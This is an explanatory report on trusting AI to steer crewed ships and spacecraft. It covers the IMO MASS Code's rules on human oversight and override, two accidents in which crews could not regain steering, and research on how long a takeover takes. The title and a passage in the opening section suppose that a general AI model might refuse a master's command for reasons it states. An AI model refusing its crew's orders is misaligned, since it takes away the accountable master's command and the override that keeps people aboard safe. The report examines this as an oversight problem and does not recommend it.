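# Trusting AI with control of crewed ships and spacecraft, and keeping oversight when it refuses commands

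## What a ship's AI does today and who is in command

Shipboard AI is software that decides on and carries out actions in running a ship or spacecraft. It ranges from a navigation system that alters course to avoid a fishing boat to a general AI model, like those behind chatbots, that works through a task with tools people have given it. Automatic steering is about a century old. Newer software also monitors the sea, identifies which nearby vessels are a danger and, in a few trials, chooses the manoeuvre. The stakes are highest on a crewed vessel, meaning a ship or spacecraft with people aboard, whether or not they steer it, because those people suffer the consequences of a mistake and may be the only ones close enough to correct it.

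The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency that sets safety rules for shipping, adopted its first code for autonomous ships in May 2026. The *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* is voluntary for now, but a binding version should enter into force in January 2032, according to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026). IMO defines an autonomous ship loosely, as one that can operate independently of human interaction "to a varying degree". The technology must augment or replace work that the crew would otherwise do in controlling the ship, so more automation alone is not enough to qualify.

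### From autopilot to autonomous navigation

IMO defines a control action as acquiring information, analysing it, making a decision and implementing it. The more of these four parts the software performs, the further up the scale the system sits.

The simplest of these systems is the autopilot, or heading control system. An officer sets a compass heading, and the autopilot turns the rudder in proportion to the difference between that and the ship's actual heading. It eases off as the bow swings back so that the ship does not overshoot, and adds a slowly growing correction if the wind keeps pushing the bow to one side. It does not account for the ship's position, so a ship can hold a perfect heading and still drift sideways onto a reef. With a track-keeping system, the officer plots a route, and the system uses satellite fixes to steer back to it when wind or current pushes the ship off. SOLAS,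 the main safety convention for merchant shipping, requires ships of 10,000 gross tonnage and above to carry equipment of this kind, so its use is routine in ocean trade. Neither system steers around other ships, and people still keep the lookout and choose the course.

AI lookout systems acquire and analyse information about nearby traffic. Their software detects vessels and buoys in camera images, day and night, and combines these detections with radar and the position signals that ships broadcast. It uses each vessel's bearing, range and speed to calculate how close that vessel will come and how soon. Two ships six nautical miles apart and heading straight for each other at 15 knots each will meet in twelve minutes, and an early warning gives the officer more of that time to act. Some products also propose a course change, which the officer can accept or reject.

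Systems of this type are already in wide commercial use. The Maritime Executive's *AI Navigation's Advocates Put a Premium on Human Skill* reports that Torsten Pedersen, who now runs ship management for the container line CMA CGM's owned fleet, earlier took one of them, Orca AI, from limited trials to 100 ships at the shipowner Seaspan. His team there also used the system's recordings to review how captains handled arrivals and departures, and saw safety improve at once, though that is the judgement of people who favour the product and comes without accident figures. The South Korean shipbuilding group HD Hyundai fits its new ships as standard with a navigation support system from Avikus, its autonomy company.

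An autonomous navigation system performs all four parts. IMO defines it as a system that can navigate a ship without human intervention "under specified conditions", and no one is offering a system for all conditions. Moving from advice to autonomy can be a small technical change, in which engineers connect the software's recommended course to the rudder and the engines, but it matters a great deal to the officer on watch. The ship will now turn unless somebody stops it.

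Much of the work at this level is still testing. The software company Robosys ran its VOYAGER AI system through 55 simulated traffic scenarios at MARIN, the Dutch maritime research institute, according to MarineLink's *Robosys Validates VOYAGER AI Maritime Autonomy Software* (2026). The scenarios included head-on, crossing and overtaking encounters, some with several ships at once. The word "Validates" in the title overstates the result, because MARIN is still developing the testbed and intends to validate systems with it only once it is mature. Outside simulation, an inland container vessel has navigated through the Port of Rotterdam in a demonstration, according to The Maritime Executive's *Rotterdam Demonstration Marks Milestone in Autonomous Inland Shipping*.

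The plan closest to ordinary deep-sea trade is the "conditional unmanned bridge" of the shipowner Polaris Shipping. In June, ABS (2026), an American classification society (a body that checks ships against technical standards), announced an agreement to study the concept with Polaris, Avikus and HD Hyundai Heavy Industries, but it is not yet being tried at sea. The watch would leave the bridge only in defined low-risk conditions such as open-ocean passage, as MarineLink's *ABS and Partners to Develop Conditional Unmanned Bridge* (2026) explained, and the crew would remain aboard. The test case is an ore carrier of 325,000 deadweight tonnes. Polaris will use the ship's own operating data to decide when the bridge can be left empty, and The Maritime Executive's *Polaris Evaluates "Unmanned Bridge" for Open-Ocean Navigation* adds that it will also consider crew response times. Response time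 is the hard part of the design, because someone who is asleep or in the engine room when the alarm sounds needs time to reach the bridge, understand the situation and assume control safely. The software has to keep the ship safe for at least that long, an interval called the takeover time.

Avikus's co-chief executive, Jaeho Kang, expects the unmanned bridge to be the first form of autonomous shipping to reach the market under the MASS Code. He has a system to sell, but the sceptics do not really contradict him. Pedersen doubts that he will see unmanned ships in his lifetime, except in trials, because nobody will want a ship stuck in the Pacific with no one aboard. That is a much stronger reason to keep a crew on the ship than to keep someone on the bridge at night with nothing in sight. Lloyd's Register's *SK Shipping and HD Hyundai team up with LR* (2026) announced a second Korean project,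 which also aims at smaller crews and unmanned bridges rather than crewless ships.

The most ambitious scheme for passenger ships is on the Lavik–Oppedal crossing in western Norway, a 20-minute, 5.6-kilometre trip over the Sognefjord. The operator, Fjord1 (2024), signed a contract with the Norwegian roads authority to automate 23 functions on four new electric ferries. Together, these functions would let the ferries run their timetable without a person steering. A control centre ashore would monitor the ferries and could steer them remotely. The supplier, HAV Group (2024), planned automatic crossing and docking for 2027 and autonomous navigation for 2028. This order is sensible because crossing and docking follow the same short route each time, while autonomous navigation presumably includes deciding how to respond to other traffic on the fjord.

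In August 2026, Shippax's *Fjord1 to begin operations on busy E39 corridor* (2026) reported that Fjord1 would open its service on 1 September with four older vessels because the Turkish yard had not finished the new autonomous ferries. The new ferries were due in the autumn, and each would enter service individually after testing. Maritimt's *New milestone for autonomous ferries in full-scale operation* counted delivery as complete once the third and fourth ferries had been launched, but a ship can be launched before it is finished, and the Shippax account is more specific. Even if all four have since reached Norway, the published timetable has none of them crossing autonomously before 2027. Each will carry up to 399 passengers. The IMO wrote the MASS Code for cargo ships, so it does not cover the project that would entrust the most people to an autonomous navigation system.

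Kei (2026), a vice president of ABS, argues in *MASS Momentum* that higher levels of autonomy are not always better and that the right level depends on the operation and its risks. A ship may also move up and down the autonomy scale during one voyage. The Polaris carrier, for example, would have an empty bridge in mid-ocean and a full one off the coast.

### Spacecraft

Spaceflight reached this point much earlier. Two uncrewed Soviet craft docked automatically in 1967, and crewed spacecraft now normally dock with space stations this way. SpaceX's Crew Dragon, which carries astronauts to the International Space Station, measures its distance and alignment with its own sensors and fires its thrusters to correct them. It pauses at set points, the last about 20 metres from the station, while controllers on the ground decide whether it should continue. The Russian Soyuz also docks automatically,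 and both craft return to Earth automatically, including re-entry and parachute opening. The Space Shuttle was the main exception, since its commanders flew the final minutes of the landing by hand. Crews today mostly supervise, though NASA still requires that they have some means of manual control.

This record is impressive, but it does not carry over easily to ships. A docking spacecraft approaches a single target whose position and motion are known precisely, and a team on the ground has rehearsed the approach. The spacecraft also has no other traffic to avoid, whereas a ferry on the Sognefjord may encounter a kayak.

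### Three kinds of software

The word "AI" in a product's name reveals little about what is inside it. For questions of trust, three kinds of software need separating.

Rule-based control software follows instructions that engineers wrote in advance. A ship's autopilot is a simple example. The same heading error and settings produce the same rudder command, and an engineer can look up the rule behind it. Spacecraft docking software is far more elaborate, but it is also largely rule-based.

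Engineers train a perception system by showing a neural network a great many labelled images of ships, buoys and open water, and adjusting it until its labels match theirs. They don't write a rule for recognising a fishing boat, and they can't simply read one off the trained network. Such a system can outperform a tired lookout on the objects it was trained on and still miss something unusual, such as a half-submerged container. Autonomous navigation systems commonly combine trained perception, which identifies what is around the ship, with a planning program that selects the manoeuvre, often using collision regulations written into it as rules.

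Developers train general AI models on an enormous range of text, images and tasks. When such a model acts as an agent, a user gives it a goal in ordinary language, and the model chooses its own steps and issues commands to other software. Nobody can list in advance everything it might do. Unlike an autopilot, it can also weigh an order against its other instructions and refuse to carry it out.

Of the three kinds of AI, rule-based software steers ships on ocean passages and spacecraft in orbit every day. Trained perception helps steer when an autonomous navigation system acts on what its cameras detect, so far mainly in trials and demonstrations. No general AI model steers any of the ships or spacecraft described above. Evidence about one kind is therefore weak evidence about another. A shipowner could learn very little from ten thousand clean dockings about how a general model would behave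 as an officer of the watch, and an alarming laboratory result about a general model is no reason to distrust a ferry's docking system.

### Control and command

When a large ship enters harbour, a helmsman often steers on the orders of the master, the person in legal command of a merchant ship. The master orders "starboard ten", and the helmsman repeats the order, puts the rudder ten degrees to starboard and reports that it is there. The helmsman has control, which means acting on the ship's systems, while the master has command, which is the authority to decide what the ship does and the duty to answer for it. If the ship runs aground because the order was wrong, the master must explain, not the helmsman who carried it out correctly. The master is still in command while asleep in the cabin, and the officer on the bridge acts on the master's behalf.

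An autopilot replaces the helmsman but does not change who is in command. An autonomous navigation system also makes decisions that the officer of the watch used to make, such as when to give way and by how much, but those decisions are still delegated. Under the MASS Code, a human master stays responsible in every mode of operation, and IMO adds that this holds even when the master is not on board. The master's counterpart on a spacecraft is the commander, who leads the crew, although on the International Space Station the commander works under a flight director on the ground who directs operations. Spaceflight has divided authority between the vessel and the ground from the start, an arrangement that shipping is only now getting used to.

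People ashore can operate some or all of a ship's functions from a remote operations centre. Krogness's *Autonomous Technology Makes it Possible to be a Mariner* describes uncrewed vessels that navigate themselves and notify navigators on land when they need support, with one shore crew watching several vessels at once. The IMO defines overriding as taking over a function that is under autonomous or remote operation, so a master on the bridge who takes the steering back from a human operator ashore is also overriding.

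The operational envelope sets out the conditions, capabilities and limits within which a vessel has approval to operate. It covers the waters, traffic, weather and communications coverage, and specifies which tasks belong to people and which to software. A fallback state is a condition, defined in advance, that the vessel enters when it can no longer stay inside that envelope. A ferry might stop and hold position in mid-fjord, and a spacecraft approaching a station might back away to a safe distance. A good fallback state can be hard to find at sea, because a ship that stops in a busy strait endangers the vessels behind it. If one camera fails but the remaining sensors suffice, the ship carries on in what IMO calls a degraded state. If the vessel cannot maintain its fallback state, the crew or the shore centre turns to a contingency plan.

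### Three questions about trust

Whether such a system deserves trust with people aboard depends on several questions that need different evidence. One is whether it performs well enough. For the Lavik–Oppedal ferries, that means docking and avoiding traffic at least as safely as a good crew does, in winter, over thousands of crossings. Another is whether people can take back control. A good performance record does not show that they can, and may even make it less likely, because the crew of a system that almost never fails may be out of practice or too far from the bridge when it does.

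If an autopilot does not respond to a command, something has broken, and the crew switch to hand steering and call an engineer. A general AI model, however, could choose not to obey, for reasons that it can state and that might be good. The master, who is accountable for the ship in a way that the model is not, would then have to decide whether to listen.

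## What the rules mean by human control of a ship

The MASS Code took effect on 1 July 2026 as resolution MSC.595(111) of IMO's Maritime Safety Committee. It is not binding, so its provisions use "should" instead of "shall" and governments can choose not to apply them. It still matters because it describes in some detail what the people in charge of an autonomous ship need to be able to do. A flag State, the country that registers a ship, can now check a proposed design against a common text.

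### Which ships the Code covers

IMO limited the Code to cargo ships under the general part of SOLAS and the remote operations centres that serve them. It left out high-speed cargo craft, warships, naval auxiliaries and other government ships on non-commercial service. A cargo ship comes under the Code only when the flag State's maritime authority, the Administration, decides that existing rules are impracticable or insufficient for the ship's autonomous or remote functions. The rest of SOLAS and the collision regulations still apply. An autonomous ship has no privileges over other ships and must be as safe as people expect a conventional ship to be.

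The Code applies to each function separately. If software handles collision avoidance and officers do everything else, the provisions on collision avoidance apply, even with a full crew aboard. The Polaris ore carrier would fit this description.

IMO also kept the Code neutral about technology, so it doesn't explicitly distinguish between rule-based software, trained perception and general AI models. Two of its software principles do so indirectly. Software should have an "explicit and well-defined" operational design domain, meaning the range of conditions in which it can work as intended, and its decision-making should be transparent and explainable throughout its life. A track-keeping system easily meets both principles, but it is hard to see how a shipowner would demonstrate that a general model that chooses its own steps meets either.

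### What the people in charge must be able to do

Section 8.7 of the Code, on human oversight and control, covers everyone responsible for managing the ship's operations, aboard or ashore. According to IMO, they should be able to understand and interpret the system's output, supervise it and verify the decisions it initiates, and intervene or override it. Supervision is qualified by "as appropriate" and intervention by "if required", but understanding is unqualified. That seems right, because an officer who cannot tell what the system is doing cannot judge whether it needs stopping.

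The same people should have "ample time and sufficient information" to understand the situation and assume responsibility. IMO did not specify how long "ample time" is. Takeover time probably varies too much between ships and waters for one number to fit, but without one, a shipowner can argue that two minutes is ample.

The hardest provision to satisfy is section 8.7.2, under which the people responsible should "always be able and prepared" to take over autonomous functions "without risk to the outcome of the task". Every handover carries some risk, so an Administration assessing an unmanned bridge will have to read "without risk" as "low risk" and decide how much risk is acceptable.

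Section 10.7, on controllability, turns these abilities into requirements on the software. The software should give operators accurate, timely and unambiguous information, and show at any time how its task is going. It should let them adjust or override its behaviour quickly enough to keep risk and disruption low. It should also confirm their instructions where necessary, as a helmsman repeats a rudder order. This puts part of the burden on the manufacturer, because a display that nobody can interpret under pressure is a defect in the ship that more crew training would not fix.

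Under the rules' chapter on alarms, one situation should produce no more than one alert where practicable, since an officer facing many alerts has to work out which one matters. The master should receive alerts at all times, wherever the watch is. Once an emergency alarm has sounded, designated people, including the master, should be able to take control of the ship until the emergency is over.

### One master, and where that person must be

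IMO keeps a human master responsible in every mode of operation, and the master should have the means to intervene. Several masters may take turns during a voyage, but only one should be responsible at any time. The master should be aboard if there are "crew or persons on board", and may otherwise work from a remote operations centre.

This last rule is the most important in the Code for a crewed vessel. Command of a crewed cargo ship must stay aboard, but control may move ashore. The rule doesn't require the master, or anyone else, to be on the bridge. Remote operators may share the watch with the crew if the lines of authority between them are clear, so a person ashore could be watching the traffic while the master sleeps aboard.

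When command moves to a centre, or from one centre to another, the incoming master should have enough time to get to know the ship and the situation before taking responsibility. The shipping company's safety procedures should also preserve the master's long-established "overriding authority" to make the final decision on safety, even against the company's wishes.

The Code limits the number of masters per ship but has no rule on the number of ships per master. An IMO working group had earlier supported, in principle, letting one master be responsible for several autonomous ships at once. In a draft submission included in the Council of the European Union's *Proposed Amendments to chapter 15 (Human Element) of the MASS Code* (2025), Germany and its co-sponsors wanted to keep the existing manning principles for now and explore the idea during a later trial phase. The question matters a great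 deal for the economics of crewless ships but hardly arises for crewed ones, since a master can't be aboard two ships at once.

The Code also doesn't settle how much of the work the master can pass to someone else, even though it makes the master responsible for everything. IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th session* (2026) records that the committee saw no need, at this stage, for separate provisions on delegating the master's tasks and duties.

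### Approval beforehand, override afterwards

A voyage plan sets out the route a ship will follow and the dangers along it. Under the Code, an autonomous navigation system may write one, but it should not be possible for the system to use the plan, or any modification of it, until the master has checked and approved it. The word "possible" calls for a lock in the software rather than just a procedure in a manual. A routing program that finds a cheaper way around a storm can propose it but must wait for the master's approval. The system should also have a means of ensuring that the plan it receives is safe, which raises the question of what it does with an unsafe plan.

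Avoiding other ships works differently. IMO has the system follow the planned route within limits on how far it may stray, and alert the master if conditions call for a departure from the plan. Inside those limits it can give way to a fishing boat without anyone's approval, since waiting for approval might make the manoeuvre too late. The master controls the route mostly by approving it in advance, and controls individual manoeuvres by being able to stop them.

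That makes the override the most important piece of equipment in the arrangement. Section 16.5 says people should be able to override the navigation system from any place where someone can control navigation. The override should be simple to operate, immediate, and independent of the systems being controlled. If it were a button on the navigation system's own touchscreen, a frozen computer would disable both the steering and the override. A separate switch that cuts the computer's connection to the rudder would still work, whether the computer had frozen or was running normally but kept control when the crew tried to take over.

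An immediate override gives the officer control of the rudder in about a second, but the officer still needs time to decide which way to turn it, which is why the Code also needs the provision on ample time.

People aboard and ashore might try to steer the ship at the same time. The Code therefore allows control from only one location at a time. Both the ship and the centre should clearly display which location is in control, and control must not lapse during a transfer. If the navigation system fails completely, the ship should have another safe way to operate.

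The detailed rules on voyage plans and overrides are in a part of the Code whose chapters an Administration may agree to waive, depending on what the ship does. The general ability to intervene and override is in the part that applies to every ship under the Code. The text does not forbid waiving the navigation chapter for a ship that navigates itself, though an Administration would need an unusual reason to do so.

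### Responsible without being able to act

The IMO MASS Code identifies who is responsible for a ship's operation, but that person may lack the information, time, authority or means to act. For example, a master ashore whose camera picture has frozen remains answerable for a ship they can no longer see. In *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control*, Leite Neves da Luz, a law-of-the-sea scholar at Dalhousie University, calls this a capability gap. Neves da Luz argues that it describes the danger more precisely than the "responsibility gap" often raised in debates about autonomous ships, in which a machine causes harm and no person answers for it. The paper distinguishes operational responsibility from legal liability, which the Code does not settle.

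He divides control into four dimensions, and the first, the epistemic, is what the master can know. In his view, the master needs accurate and intelligible information about the ship, its surroundings and the basis on which the system acts. This need not cover every computational step, only enough to judge whether an output is reliable in the current conditions. This reading is sensible, since a stricter one would probably exclude every trained network. But it is hard to apply if, for example, a camera system mistakes a drifting container for open water and reports nothing, because the master then has no output to judge.

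The temporal dimension is whether people still have time to act usefully. They can lose that time to a slow satellite link, a confusing screen or a system that acts faster than they can follow. The organisational dimension is who may give orders to whom among the master, the crew, the remote operators and the company. This is harder to settle when one centre runs several ships and two of them raise alarms at once.

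Neves da Luz calls the last dimension evidentiary. Investigators should be able to reconstruct from the ship's records what happened and whether anyone could realistically have intervened. Good records don't help the master during the emergency, but they are the only way to find out afterwards that a capability gap existed. Without them, the blame will tend to fall on whoever was formally listed as responsible.

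He writes mainly about masters ashore. The rule that keeps the master on a crewed ship removes part of the problem, because that master can reach the controls without a satellite link. Much of the problem returns when the bridge is empty, because a master asleep two decks below has full authority and a working override but, for the first few minutes after the alarm, almost none of the information needed to use them.

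### What the flag State owes

The capability gap matters legally under the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea. Article 94 requires every State to "effectively exercise its jurisdiction and control" over ships that fly its flag, and to ensure that each has a suitably qualified master and officers in charge. Leite Neves da Luz observes that the convention does not make the bridge the legal source of command. Having the master ashore is therefore not unlawful in itself. But control must be effective, and a flag State has a weak claim to be exercising effective control if it approves a ship whose master cannot in practice intervene.

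For now, the Code only gives Administrations a common framework for making that judgement. Article 94 also requires States to conform to "generally accepted" international regulations, and Neves da Luz cautions that a voluntary code does not automatically count as one. A government does not breach Article 94 merely by ignoring the Code, but it must still show effective control in some other way.

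Under Article 98, a flag State must require its masters to help anyone in danger at sea and, on learning of people in distress, to go to them with all possible speed where this is reasonable. A master ashore could turn a crewless ship towards a life raft within minutes, but getting exhausted people aboard would be harder. The Code therefore provides for rescue equipment that works without a crew and a safe place to keep survivors. Neves da Luz argues that formally appointing a master cannot satisfy Article 98 if the ship's design makes rescue impossible.

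Read literally, the rule on where the master must be also conflicts with the rescue provisions. A crewless ship that picks up survivors has persons on board, so it would need a master aboard too. IMO cannot have meant this, since the same chapter gives survivors a way to talk to the remote operations centre, but the adopted text does not resolve the conflict.

A crewed ship already has people aboard to carry out a rescue. Article 98 requires the software to let the ship leave its approved route as soon as the master decides to help.

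### Whether a supervised ship is still autonomous

In *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, Friedman (2026), a specialist in international law at the University of Haifa, points to an apparent contradiction in the Code. As she reads it, an autonomous ship is one whose systems work without human assistance or interaction, yet the Code also requires human oversight, human-centred design and minimum manning. She questions whether any function could then be completely autonomous in practice, and adds that section 8.7.2 acknowledges the tension without elaborating on it. She worked from an advanced draft in June 2026, before the final text was public.

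The adopted wording removes most of the contradiction. IMO applies "autonomous" to processes and equipment and defines it by what they can do under specified conditions, so they can meet the definition while a person stands by. Similarly, most people would still call a passenger lift that runs without an attendant automatic, even though it has an emergency stop.

Section 8.7.2 fits this reading. It recognizes that operating a ship without any human interaction "has limitations", and therefore calls for people who can take over. Section 2.3 also supports this reading by applying the Code to individual functions, even where people on board handle others. For example, collision avoidance can be autonomous for six hours in mid-ocean on a ship whose engine room has never been autonomous.

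The manning requirement is also weaker than Friedman feared. The adopted text lets remote operators fill positions that would otherwise need crew, so an Administration could approve a ship with nobody aboard. Friedman also asked whether a remote operations centre might run without people. The definitions suggest it could not, since they describe a remote operator as "a qualified person".

Some of her objection is still a practical problem. If the responsible people must always be prepared to take over, autonomy saves a shipowner less than the word implies. There will be pressure to interpret "prepared" loosely, and after months without an incident those people may do little actual oversight. The Code lets each Administration decide how much readiness is enough, so two flag States could decide differently about the same unmanned bridge.

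### From a voluntary code to a binding one

Binding rules will need a new chapter of SOLAS. According to MarineLink's *IMO Outlines Plans for Binding Rules for Autonomous Ships*, IMO will start work on the mandatory text in 2028 and expects to adopt it by 1 July 2030, to take effect on 1 January 2032. Governments and companies will first report how the voluntary Code works in practice, during an "experience-building phase".

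Earlier dates have slipped. After the committee's 2022 session, DNV, a classification society, reported that a mandatory code might enter into force on 1 January 2028. By 2024, the voluntary Code was due in May 2025 and the mandatory one in 2032, according to the road map reported by MarineLink. The voluntary Code came a year late but the 2032 date has not changed, which leaves less time for trials between the two.

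The trial phase does not yet have a framework. A working group was to draft one at the May 2026 session if time permitted, but IMO records that it ran out of time. The committee passed the job to its next session, which had not begun as of 5 December and will run from 14 to 18 December 2026, according to IMO's *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee* (2026). Delegates still have to agree on what ships should report, in what format, and where the data will go. Saudi Arabia also proposed that the Code include human-automation interaction, which directly affects whether oversight works, but the committee put the proposal off until the trial phase.

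South Korea has already proposed three stages for the phase, modelled on the trial period for the ballast water convention, and Japan has proposed a standard feedback form. Leite Neves da Luz wants the phase to test difficult moments rather than count voyages without casualties. He suggests testing transfers of command between centres, communications failures, software updates that change who does what, and attempts to override the system under time pressure. He argues that near misses and failed interventions may teach more than routine operation. Shipping Australia, an industry body, also wants a stress test and warns against a passive reporting exercise. They are right, because uneventful voyages would not test the override, however many there were.

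Several delegations told the May session that the timetable's 2032 date looked unrealistic and suggested 2036 instead. IMO reports that the working group conceded 2032 was ambitious but kept 2030 as the target for adoption, adding that it might have to revisit the date.

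## Taking back the controls at sea

Crews sometimes lose control of ships whose steering works. This happened on an American destroyer in 2017 and on a New Zealand survey ship in 2024. In both cases, people authorized to take over spent about three minutes trying unsuccessfully to do so. Both ships had ordinary rule-based control equipment, with no AI steering. The crews were confused about which system or console controlled the steering, and an autonomous navigation system adds another possibility.

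To take back control of a ship, someone has to notice that it is not doing what it should, understand why, decide what to do, gain control of the rudder and engines, and then manoeuvre. The MASS Code's immediate override shortens only the fourth of these steps. The others can take much longer, and time spent on one leaves less for the rest.

### An autopilot mistaken for a breakdown

On the evening of 5 October 2024, HMNZS Manawanui was surveying the seabed beside a reef off Samoa with 75 people aboard. Two azimuth thrusters, propeller units that swivel, both drove and steered the ship. The officer of the watch could control them by hand or leave them to the autopilot. *Court of Inquiry HMNZS Manawanui*, the New Zealand Defence Force's final report on the ship's loss, reconstructs the next few minutes from the voyage recorder.

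At 18:14:47, with the reef about half a nautical mile ahead, the officer tried to turn to starboard, but the thrusters did not respond. He set a sharper angle and more power, then full power astern, but the ship sped up, evidently because the autopilot was still pointing the thrusters forwards as they took up the extra power. The ship's speed rose from about six knots when the trouble began to 10.7 knots when it struck the reef at 18:17:59. It ran on for another 365 metres before it stuck.

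The captain reached the bridge 39 seconds before the impact. The officer told her that he had full power astern and the ship was not stopping, so she began with the same mistaken belief about the controls. As the ship struck, she told him to turn instead of going astern, but that could not have worked with the autopilot on either. Nobody switched it off until 18:27:40, almost 13 minutes after the first failed turn, when someone on the bridge asked about taking the ship out of auto. The thrusters were responding again within about 20 seconds, but the crew could not get the ship off the reef. Everyone abandoned ship safely, and it sank the next day.

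In NZDF's *Details from interim court of inquiry report into HMNZS Manawanui incident released* (2024), the Chief of Navy said the crew had not realised the ship was still in autopilot and so believed the thruster controls had failed. The final report supports his account. The Court heard competing evidence about the cause but found no evidence of a power, steering or control failure, and the recorder picked up someone saying "it was in auto and I didn't realise" just as control came back. About a minute before the failed turn, the officer and his supervisor had been discussing machinery breakdown drills, which may have made them think of a breakdown first.

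The drill for a thruster failure would probably have saved the ship. Its first step is to take the ship out of autopilot, which would have solved the actual problem even though the crew had mistaken it for a thruster failure. This is a good argument for starting drills with a step that helps whatever the cause, because a crew with three minutes may not get the diagnosis right.

On one vessel, steering from the emergency panel automatically disconnects the computer control, according to a steering procedure from the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution (WHOI) in Massachusetts. An officer can therefore take control from that panel without having to work out what had control before.

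### Steering from the wrong console

Before dawn on 21 August 2017, the crew of the destroyer USS John S. McCain lost control of the steering to one another while overtaking a tanker, the Alnic MC, in the Singapore Strait. *Collision Between Alnic MC and the USS John S McCain* (2018), the official report by Singapore's Transport Safety Investigation Bureau, lists five places from which the crew could steer. In the system's backup manual mode, a sailor at any of them could take control without the consent of whoever had it. Miller, Rose and colleagues, who investigated the accident for the news organisation ProPublica, explain that this was meant to let sailors elsewhere steer at once if an attack destroyed the bridge.

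In the normal mode, two sailors have to press buttons to transfer control of the steering. The captain had switched to backup mode because he no longer trusted the automation, which had raised 63 alerts that month, most of them about steering. His distrust was understandable, but neither he nor the Navy clearly recognized that he was giving up this safeguard.

When the captain saw the helmsman struggling to control both steering and speed, he ordered the sailor at the next console, the lee helm, to take over the speed. At 05:20:39, control of the steering also moved to the lee helm. PassageMaker's *NTSB Report McCain Collision* lists the finding by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the American accident investigator, that a sailor, probably at the lee helm, had transferred it unintentionally. Each man's screen showed which station had control, but in a small box of green text,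 and neither of them noticed.

Naval Safety Command's *USS John S. McCain (DDG 56) Collision* records that the helmsman had been holding the rudder a few degrees to starboard against the current. Then he turned his wheel, got no response and reported a loss of steering. The rudder went to the centre, and the ship began to turn left, towards the tanker. Transferring the speed controls had also uncoupled the two propellers, so when the captain ordered the ship to slow down, only the port propeller slowed, and the starboard one pushed the bow further left. The officers kept looking for a steering fault while the propellers were turning the ship.

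The destroyer had a big red override button at the helm and another in the aft steering compartment. Each button gave control to its own station, but many of the crew thought both sent it aft. According to Miller and colleagues, a sailor in the aft compartment took control of the steering by pressing his button at 05:23:01. Seconds later a sailor on the bridge, meaning to help, pressed the one there and took control away from him. The aft station regained control at 05:23:27, and the ships collided 31 seconds later. Ten of the destroyer's sailors died and 48 were injured.

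Professional Mariner's *NTSB faults Navy oversight, training in fatal McCain collision* reports instead that nobody pressed the button on the bridge. Singapore's investigators report that the helmsman took back the steering about 15 seconds after 05:23. This fits the ProPublica account better, but it doesn't establish which control he used. In both the ProPublica and Professional Mariner accounts, the crew misunderstood the button.

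The NTSB found that pressing the bridge button when the helmsman first lost the steering, three minutes and 19 seconds before the impact, would have restored it and probably prevented the collision. The board also calculated that the destroyer could have cleared the tanker's bow until about 30 seconds before the impact, as Washington Examiner's *'30 seconds'* reports. The crew had time to use the button, which was simple and worked immediately, but they did not know which station it gave control to, and the display did little to make this clear.

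Poor training explains much of this. The chief petty officer who taught the sailors to use the system had received at most an hour of instruction, and the written procedures on the bridge did not explain how to transfer control. The 14 people on the bridge had slept an average of 4.9 hours in the previous 24. NTSB's *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC* names the Navy's lack of effective oversight as the probable cause. It also found that the touch-screen design had made the errors more likely. The Navy later decided to fit physical throttles.

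Fast takeover of the steering is only safe if everyone can see at a glance who has control. Naval Safety Command's *Shipboard Steering Casualties* describes a mariner who mistook his ringing phone for the steering alarm while his ship was resupplying another alongside, and took control in the aft compartment without the bridge's permission. Making it easier to take the steering from anywhere would not have helped in that case.

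### How long a takeover takes

Both crews were awake and had people on the bridge from the start. With the unmanned bridge that Polaris is studying, an officer would have to get there first. In *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover* (2025), Wróbel, Formela and colleagues estimated how long that takes by studying how captains come to the bridge when a junior officer calls for help. They reason that, for a captain asleep in the cabin, an ordinary ship is in effect autonomous until the call comes. In all, 47 qualified master mariners answered their online questionnaire, and 38 of them had been called up in an emergency, about 11 times each on average.

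The captains estimated that they needed 2.9 minutes in an emergency, and 6.1 minutes for a routine call, to reach the bridge and understand the situation well enough to make decisions. In their most stressful call, they recalled taking over in an average of 3.1 minutes, with 8.1 minutes available. The spread is more worrying, because nine of the 47 captains said they needed five minutes in an emergency and the slowest answers reached ten. Experience had almost no correlation with the time needed.

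These are recollections from a small sample, as the researchers acknowledge, and captains who once arrived too late may have been less willing to take part. The captains also had help from an officer on watch, whom an unmanned bridge would not have. In the most stressful cases, 27 of 37 said that this officer had handed over effectively, but only 18 said the same of the bridge's alarms and messages. An officer arriving on an empty bridge would have to rely on those alarms and messages alone. Three minutes is therefore an optimistic figure for planning.

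Suppose two ships meet head-on in mid-ocean, each doing 18 knots. They close at 36 knots, or 0.6 nautical miles a minute. If one ship's software detects the other at six miles, and the last safe turn is at two miles, there are 6.7 minutes for every step before the turn. A captain who is ready after 2.9 minutes has 3.8 minutes left to decide and act, one who needs five minutes has 1.7, and one who needs ten is not ready until the ships collide.

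This assumes that the alarm sounds as soon as the software detects the other ship. If the software first spends two minutes trying to resolve the encounter itself, a captain who needs five minutes to take over will be too late. The shortest distance at which the alarm can sound in time is the takeover time multiplied by the closing speed, plus the two miles. For a five-minute takeover, that is 2 + 0.6 × 5 = 5 miles. For a ten-minute takeover it is 8 miles, which is beyond this ship's detection range, so the owner would need better sensors or an officer who sleeps closer to the bridge.

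Recent experiments on supervising ship automation mostly study something other than taking back control. *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (2026) studies how supervisors understand a system's proposals and decide whether to accept them. Participants supervise a collision-avoidance system, watching four encounters on video and accepting or declining the manoeuvre it proposes. They also receive contrastive explanations, which describe why the system chose that manoeuvre over an alternative. Because participants can pause and rewind the video, the design is better suited to testing whether explanations improve their judgement than to measuring how quickly they would decide at sea.

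*Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) mainly covers the use of vision-language models, general AI models that interpret images as well as text, to detect hazards and choose safety manoeuvres, but it also includes a test of human takeover on a real vessel. Five participants imagined being the captain responsible for ten ferries from a control centre ashore. When an anomaly appeared on one of the ferries, they overrode an actual research vessel in a sheltered harbour. A sample of five is enough to expose a confusing interface but too small to show how long the slowest operator in a hundred would need to take control.

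Car researchers measure takeovers more directly. In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), participants in a driving simulator at Delft did a memory task while the car drove itself, and took control nine times, each time seven seconds before a collision. They then rated how much more or less time they would have liked. The seven-second figure does not apply to ships, because a driver is already in the seat. Wróbel and colleagues cite estimates of 20 seconds or more for operators who are in the control room when the alarm sounds, and their captains needed about nine times that. The method would work well for ships, though, and somebody should run it in a bridge simulator with the participant starting in a bunk down the corridor.

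### Attention and skill

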